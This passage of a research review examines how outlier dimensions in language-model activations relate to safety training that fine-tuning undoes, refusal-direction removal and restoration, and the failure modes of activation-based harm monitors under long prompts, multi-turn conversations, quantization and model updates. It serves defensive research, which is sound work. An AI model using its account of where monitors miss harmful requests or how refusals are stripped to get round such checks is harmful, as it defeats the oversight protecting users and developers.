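No published study appears to compare outlier dimensions before and after safety training or the fine-tuning that undoes it. Indirect evidence suggests that the outliers are stable. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations on the same kinds of tokens in LLaMA2-7B and its chat version. Rudman and colleagues found that the three largest outliers in GPT-2 stayed the same after fine-tuning.

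*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their activations were similar on web text but differed in later layers on instructions. The comparison uses whole activations, so it could miss a change in a single dimension.

Setting Llama 2 7B's massive activations to zero reduces its performance to chance level. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, the chat version gave harmful answers to 40% of harmful requests but still scored 48% on MMLU, well above chance, so its massive activations were almost certainly still working. Refusal may need these activations, but their collapse can't explain why this model answered harmful requests.

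Fine-tuning could still remove a smaller signal about harm from an outlier dimension without changing the dimension's usual level. To check, a researcher would measure how much each dimension's activation differs between harmful and harmless prompts, divided by that dimension's standard deviation, before and after fine-tuning. If this difference hardly changed in the outlier dimensions while refusals collapsed, damage to a signal stored there could not explain the collapse. If it shrank, the researcher would need to compare the drop with that in ordinary dimensions.

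A more direct test would be to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmful request and copy the original's values in the outlier dimensions into the fine-tuned model. If this restored refusals, and copying equally large differences in ordinary dimensions did not, that would be strong evidence that the outlier dimensions carry a signal that contributes to refusal.

### Shallow alignment

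Safety might also be fragile because it affects only the start of an answer. Nguyen and colleagues credit the idea, known as shallow alignment, to a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Safety training may work mainly by making openings such as "I cannot" more likely, since the rest of the refusal follows naturally from them. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions teaches the model to open helpfully, and a harmful answer can follow just as naturally from that opening.

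Zhang and colleagues found that refusals tend to open the same way. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for its answers to normal instructions appeared only about 1% of the time. They call these formulaic refusals "outlier modes", a term for unusual outputs that is unrelated to outlier dimensions.

They then trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a natural response that fitted each request. It learned both fixed sentences within about 100 steps. In a separate check on four prompts, the size of the gradient at the output layer was 59 for a fixed refusal, 54 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7 for natural responses. Learning a fixed refusal therefore looks much like learning any other fixed sentence.

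Training on natural responses helped, but safety remained fragile. After further training on harmless data, harmful answers rose from 29% to 59% in Qwen and from 11% to 70% in Mistral. Qwen's rate rose by 30 percentage points, compared with 26 when it was trained on formulaic refusals, though it started much lower.

Shallow alignment could depend on a few dimensions, since a few could decide how an answer opens. But shallow alignment would make refusals fragile even if that decision used every dimension in the model, so fragility alone is poor evidence that safety depends on only a few.

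### Losing the separation between harmful and harmless prompts

Another explanation is that safety training separates harmful prompts from harmless ones by changing the weights only slightly, and that fine-tuning blurs this separation. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues that attributes the failures of safety training to such minimal changes in MLP weights.

Tan and colleagues measured the separation in each layer as

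S = (distance between the average harmless and average harmful activation) / (average distance of an activation from its own group's average)

S fell in most layers of Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning, and fell further when the data included more harmful examples. The researchers also generated answers directly from the activations of intermediate layers. In the original model, nearly all answers to harmful requests were refusals from about layer 20 onwards. With enough harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the refusal rate stayed below 20% even at layer 30.

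S averages activations over every token in a prompt, so massive activations make it depend on prompt length. But fine-tuning doesn't change a prompt's length, so if the massive activations also stayed the same, the drop in S must come from changes in other activations.

Loss of separation between harmful and harmless activations can't fully explain why fine-tuned models stop refusing. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a publicly available fine-tuned model that no longer refused, although its harmful and harmless activations were still 5.4 standard deviations apart. The paper suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model produces its output but left the middle layers unchanged. A model can evidently represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In such a model, the dimensions that represent harm might show no damage,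 wherever they are.

### Strengthening the refusal direction

If fine-tuning can weaken refusals, a small change to the weights might strengthen them. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried this with rank-one safety injection, which changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. For an input z, the change adds α(w̄ · z) along ŝ to the matrix's output.

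The injection acts on a direction, but outliers can still affect its strength, because w̄ · z equals the average of all the entries in the output that the original matrix would have produced. If one entry were 100 and the others averaged about zero, the outlier would determine nearly all of the injection's strength. Rotating the model would change that average.

The injection raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 81% to 99.5% in Yi 6B Chat and from 98% to 99% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 91% to 37%. MMLU scores hardly changed, but the smallest Qwen model's refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 7 percentage points.

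The order of injection and fine-tuning made a large difference in Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Treatment | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 82.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then injection | 85.5% |
| Injection, then fine-tuning | 98.6% |

If fine-tuning only subtracted a fixed amount along the refusal direction, adding that amount before or after fine-tuning should have the same effect. The effects differed, so fine-tuning probably changed something else, such as the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* reports drift that fits this explanation. However, this comparison covered only one model, and injecting a direction after fine-tuning worked in several models that other developers had trained not to refuse.

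### Making safety less sensitive to small changes

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tried to make refusals survive small disturbances of any kind. They first gave a model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then used zeroth-order optimization, which estimates a gradient without computing it directly. It adds a random change v to the weights θ, subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses:

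estimated gradient = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β × v

where β sets the size of the change. Because the method measures the loss at disturbed weights, it favours solutions that still work when the weights shift slightly.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct after rounding its weights and activations to 4 bits. It gave harmful answers to 37% of harmful requests, as measured by one safety classifier. Ordinary safety training lowered this to 25%, and adding the zeroth-order steps lowered it to 18%. Other gains were mostly smaller, and without rounding or noise the zeroth-order steps made almost no difference. Replacing them with ten more steps of ordinary training worked less well, so longer training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

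This method acts on whole layers, not on individual directions or dimensions. The researchers chose the layers by measuring how much noise and rounding in each one weakened safety. They tested only noise and rounding, so the results don't show whether refusals would survive fine-tuning.

### Restoring safety while compressing the model

Tan and colleagues' method, Q-realign, comes closest to acting on individual dimensions. It restores refusals after fine-tuning by adjusting how the model is rounded to 8 bits. The adjustable settings include a scale for each dimension and limits that clip the weights. The method keeps each layer's output close to the fine-tuned model's for harmless prompts, but for harmful prompts it pushes activations towards the harmful side of a probe trained on the original model.

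In Llama 2 7B Chat fine-tuned with 5% harmful data, harmful answers fell from 40% to 8%, while the MMLU score fell only from 48.0% to 47.2%. With 10% harmful data, harmful answers fell from 67% to 4% in Gemma 2 9B and from 60% to 6% in Qwen2.5-7B. Rounding to 4 bits reduced Llama's harmful answers to 3%, but its MMLU score dropped to 28%, so the model mostly stopped giving useful answers.

Q-realign's scales do not show that individual dimensions store safety. The method divides each input dimension by its scale and multiplies the matching weights by the same number. In exact arithmetic the scales cancel, so they affect the model's output only through rounding and clipping. At 8 bits rounding errors are usually small, so much of the effect may come from clipping, which changes weights throughout each layer.

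Tan and colleagues trained their probes with sparse logistic regression, which favours probes that use few dimensions, but they don't report which dimensions the probes used. A list would show whether outliers were among them, although sparse regression may select a high-variance dimension partly because a small weight on it is enough. Adjusting the other dimensions while keeping the outliers' scales fixed would then show whether restoring refusals depends on adjusting the outliers.

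## What outlier dimensions mean for monitoring

To prevent misuse, AI companies supplement refusals with monitors that check for harmful requests. Some of these monitors read the model's activations, combining thousands of numbers of very different sizes into a single score. An outlier dimension can therefore distort the score even if that dimension plays no part in refusal.

### How a probe turns activations into an alarm

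The simplest monitor of this kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of an activation x by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold τ:

score = w · x + b, with an alarm if score > τ

Developers fit w and b to labelled examples and then choose the threshold τ, often so that about 1% of harmless prompts cause false alarms. Researchers use AUROC to compare probes without choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and random guessing would give 50%.

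A linear probe can, in principle, compensate for a dimension's large scale by giving it a smaller weight. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that rescaling dimensions doesn't change whether a linear probe can separate two groups, but can affect how well training finds the separation.

A dimension's scale affects a probe when developers penalise large weights, which they often do to prevent overfitting. Suppose an ordinary dimension has a standard deviation of 1, an outlier has one of 80, and harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by half a standard deviation in both. To raise the probe's score by 1, the ordinary dimension needs a weight of 2, but the outlier needs only 0.025. A penalty on squared weights is 6,400 times smaller for the outlier, so the probe will rely more on the outlier, even if the difference in that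 dimension arose by chance in a small training set.

Unscaled distances have the same problem. The outlier contributes as much to the average squared distance between two activations as 6,400 ordinary dimensions combined. It would also dominate the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. With 4,095 other dimensions that are ordinary and independent, it would account for 61% of the variance, about the same share as dimension 458 in Qwen2.5-7B. A monitor that keeps only the first few components could keep the outlier and discard the signal about harm.

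### A cosine monitor before and after standardization

Cosine similarity has no weights that could compensate for an outlier dimension. Suppose a monitor uses it to compare each prompt's activation with the average harmful activation, (50, 3), and the average harmless one, (50, 1), and raises an alarm if the prompt is more similar to the harmful average. The first dimension is unrelated to harm and has a standard deviation of 20, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.

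A harmful prompt with the activation (80, 3) has the same value in the second dimension as the harmful average. But its cosine similarity is higher with the harmless average (0.99985) than with the harmful one (0.99975), so the monitor misses it.

Standardization puts all dimensions on the same scale:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension i over a reference set of activations. If the means are 50 and 2, the prompt becomes (1.5, 1), the harmful average (0, 1) and the harmless average (0, −1). The prompt's similarity is now 0.55 to the harmful average and −0.55 to the harmless average, so the monitor raises an alarm. Subtracting the means without dividing by the standard deviations would give similarities of only 0.03 and −0.03.

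Timkey and van Schijndel tested such corrections by comparing the similarity of words' activations with human ratings of the words' similarity. Standardization was the most reliable and helped in nearly every layer of four models. Subtracting the mean did little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions vary too much.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders. In the nine encoders where a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative to cosine improved the correlation with the correct labels by 0.055 on average, compared with only 0.001 in the other ten. The tasks involved sentence meaning, not harm, but the share of variance in the largest dimension is an easy warning sign to compute.

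A trained probe can still use cosine similarities even when they are all close to 1. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained a probe on each activation's angles to 600 example texts. On BeaverTails, the probe detected unsafe answers with an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary probe. Rogue dimensions are therefore mainly a danger for monitors that apply a fixed rule to raw similarities.

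The choice of divisor also matters. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides each feature by its root-mean-square value before training a safety probe. This makes sense for features that are usually zero, but it would almost erase the variation in a massive activation. An activation with a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 would have a standard deviation of only 0.055 after scaling, compared with 1 for an ordinary dimension centred on zero.

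### Which token to read

Massive activations occur at particular tokens, so anyone building a monitor has to choose carefully which tokens it reads. The first token of a fixed chat template has the same activations for every request, so no probe can detect harm there. Even without a template, Timkey and van Schijndel found that first-position activations in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions.

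Many probes read the last token before the model's answer, where information from the whole request is available. But chat templates often end with a line break, and in LLaMA2-7B a line break has massive activations only if no period or line break came before it. A probe that puts weight on a massive dimension could respond to punctuation instead of harm.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens makes the result depend on prompt length, just as it does for a refusal direction. Taking the highest score of any token could be worse. If a probe gives a weight of 0.01 to a dimension that is 2,557 on the first token, that dimension alone adds about 26 to the token's score, whatever the request is.

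The same token can also spoil standardization. If the reference set for 20-token prompts included it, the dimension's standard deviation would rise to about 560, and a difference of 1 on a later token would shrink to 0.002 standard deviations. The builder should therefore compute means and standard deviations only from the kind of token that the monitor reads.

### Would a few dimensions be enough?

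Monitoring only a few dimensions would save very little computation. A full linear probe on Gemma 2 2B needs 2,304 multiplications per token, while the model performs billions. The main benefit would be that people could inspect the monitor more easily.

How much accuracy a probe loses by using only a few dimensions depends on how the signal is spread. Suppose a probe using all 2,304 dimensions separates harmful from harmless prompts by three standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 98%. If the dimensions were independent and carried equal signal, any 23 of them would separate the groups by only 0.3 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 58%. Real dimensions are correlated, so a few could do much better than this. In fine-tuning experiments by Rudman and colleagues, a single outlier dimension performed nearly as well as the full model in GPT-2 but much worse in BERT.

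A literature search found no study that compares a probe on outlier dimensions with a full probe for harm, refusal or deception. The closest comparison uses the features of a transcoder, a tool that rewrites an MLP block's computation in terms of thousands of mostly inactive features. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) reports that a probe on 50 selected features of Gemma 2 2B separated refused harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUROC of 65.7%, compared with 66.8% for a probe on all 2,301 active features. The smaller probe did almost as well, but neither was accurate enough to be a useful monitor.

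Full probes on residual stream activations can do much better. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports a median AUROC of 94.6% for detecting harmful requests and 99.3% for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. For deception, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with an AUROC above 99.8%. That probe still missed 4% of deceptive responses on one dataset when its threshold was set for 1% false alarms.

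These figures mostly come from inputs similar to the training data. Standardized probes can still learn the wrong feature. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), probes trained to detect whether a model was being evaluated misclassified more than 94% of one new type of deployment prompt as evaluations, apparently because they had learned the prompts' format. A sparse probe could fail the same way if its few dimensions tracked punctuation or format, as some rogue dimensions do.

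### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

New kinds of input were also the main difficulty when Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens with more complex probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify each request.

| Test inputs | Error | Average linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
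|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful requests | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful conversations over several turns | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

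The linear probe failed on long prompts, probably because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens. The selected probe, which needed only short training examples, computes weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

Kramár and colleagues also combined probes with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. One such combination had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google now uses probes informed by this work in its public versions of Gemini.

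The paper doesn't examine outlier dimensions, and dilution would explain the long-prompt failure without them. But its results show that the way a monitor combines tokens can matter far more than small differences in accuracy on familiar prompts.

### Why detecting harm differs from refusing

A probe's high accuracy in detecting harmful requests from one dimension doesn't show that refusal depends on that dimension. A dimension that responds to words about weapons, for example, would help to predict which requests are harmful, but later layers might not use it to produce refusals.

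Some models also give harmful answers even when their activations contain signs that a request is harmful. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, July 2026) estimated which words a model's activations favour just before it starts to answer. It counted words related to danger, illegality and refusal, and checked whether these were more common for 313 harmful requests than for 320 harmless ones with alarming wording. In Qwen3-1.7B, this count distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 89.5%, yet the model gave harmful answers to 20.4% of the harmful requests.

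After developers removed the refusal direction from Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was only 59.3%, and 90.4% of answers were harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that this model largely no longer distinguishes harmful from harmless requests internally. But removing the refusal direction probably also suppresses words about refusal, which their measure counts. The model could still represent harm in a way that doesn't make those words more likely, so a probe trained on its activations would be a useful check.

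Swain and Dutta describe another gap between what a monitor measures and what refusal depends on. A transcoder feature can be inactive either because the prompt is unrelated to it, or because other active features push it below its threshold even though the prompt raises its activation. A probe on feature activations reads zero in both cases.

Swain and Dutta first tested whether refusal depends on such features. They selected 50 candidates in each of five models and switched them off one at a time on prompts that the model had refused. Between 78% and 100% of the candidates, when switched off, changed at least one refusal into a harmful answer. Changing one refusal is an easy criterion to meet, but switching off the strongest feature changed 82.5% of the refusals.

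They then compared refused requests with reworded versions that the model answered. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features they examined were less active after rewording, and the suppression acting on them was stronger. When they strengthened the suppression without changing the prompt, up to 29% of refusals became harmful answers, compared with 5% when they strengthened random features by the same factor. Restoring a single feature rarely brought refusals back, which suggests that refusal depends on several features.

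Measuring how strongly the input drives each feature and how strongly other features suppress it improved monitoring. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe that included these measurements reached an AUROC of 78.8%, compared with 66.8% for feature activations alone.

A probe on the residual stream doesn't necessarily have this weakness. A transcoder feature activates when a weighted sum of the stream's entries exceeds a threshold, and a linear probe can compute the same sum even when it is below that threshold. A monitor that reads only the largest dimensions could not do this unless those dimensions dominated the sum.

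### Does a monitor still work after quantization?

Companies may train a monitor on a full-precision model and then serve a quantized version, which stores weights or activations in fewer bits by rounding them. Quantization could preserve the information about harm in the activations but shift them enough that the original monitor no longer detects it reliably. Whether the information remains and whether the original monitor still works therefore need separate tests.

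Prosvirnin and colleagues tested whether the information survives. The table gives the AUROC of their word count. The 8-bit and 4-bit values are calculated from the changes they report.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit | Harmful answers, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.5% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 20.4% | 18.8% |
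| Qwen3-4B | 97.3% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 97.6% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 59.3% | 60.4% | 67.9% | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Rounding to 8 bits changed almost nothing, and rounding to 4 bits had an effect mainly in the smallest model and in the model without its refusal direction. The high rate of harmful answers after extra safety training may be a scoring error, because that model tends to offer a safe alternative instead of plainly refusing. In Qwen3-1.7B, danger recognition fell by four points but harmful answers did not increase, which also suggests that the two can change separately.

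These results are less reassuring about outliers than they seem. The 8-bit method was *LLM.int8()*, which keeps outlier dimensions in 16 bits. The 4-bit method rounds only the weights, so neither method rounds the largest activations, where outliers cause the most damage. Prosvirnin and colleagues also recalibrated their measure for each version, so they didn't test an unchanged monitor.

Duan tested unchanged probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Across 840 combinations of quantization method, monitor, layer and training run, the median loss of AUROC was 0.2 to 0.6 points, depending on the type of quantization. Only 1.9% of the combinations lost 5 points or more. One method, which rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits, did about as well as the others. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of combinations lost at least 5 points. New probes recovered nearly all of the loss, so the information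 was still present but had moved.

Outliers can nevertheless make a probe fail completely when a number format can't hold them, as happens with Gemma-3 models in one 16-bit format. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), running Gemma-3-4B in that format turned every activation at three of the four recorded layers into "not a number", so a probe there had no usable input. In the configurations that worked, changing the format or the number of prompts processed together altered only 0.076% of probe decisions on prompts. The probes classified spam and film reviews, but the overflow would disable a safety probe too.

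Studies of quantization sometimes report that it hardly changes a model's refusal direction. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) discusses one that found a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the directions before and after quantization. The paper argues that such a number means little without the sample size and the similarity that sampling noise alone would produce.

An outlier can make cosine similarity even less informative. If two directions have the same entry of 18 in a massive dimension and unrelated entries of about 0.06 in the other 4,095, their cosine similarity is still about 0.96.

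### What a monitor's builder should check

A monitor can become unusable even when its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim kept a probe and its threshold fixed while the model went through ordinary public updates. AUROC changed by no more than 0.58 points in any of the 18 main comparisons, but the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

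A shift of about 1.3 standard deviations in every score would produce such a rise without changing which prompts score highest. An outlier dimension could cause this shift. If a dimension averages 2,557 and has a weight of 0.01, a 4% change in its level moves every score by about 1. Shire and Kim did not test this explanation, but they found that resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to the target rate without new labels.

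A builder should therefore measure false alarms and misses on the exact version users will get, with the same number format and chat template. A thousand harmless prompts are barely enough to check a 1% false alarm rate, because sampling error alone would typically give results between 0.4% and 1.6%. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to 0.8–1.2%. The test set should also include long prompts, conversations with several turns, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

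The builder can train three probes on standardized activations to find out whether the monitor depends on outliers: one on all dimensions, one on only the outliers, and one on everything except the outliers. If the probe without outliers does as well as the probe on all dimensions, the monitor can leave the outliers out and avoid the problems they cause. If the outlier-only probe does well, the builder should test it on prompts matched for length, punctuation and topic before concluding that it detects harm.
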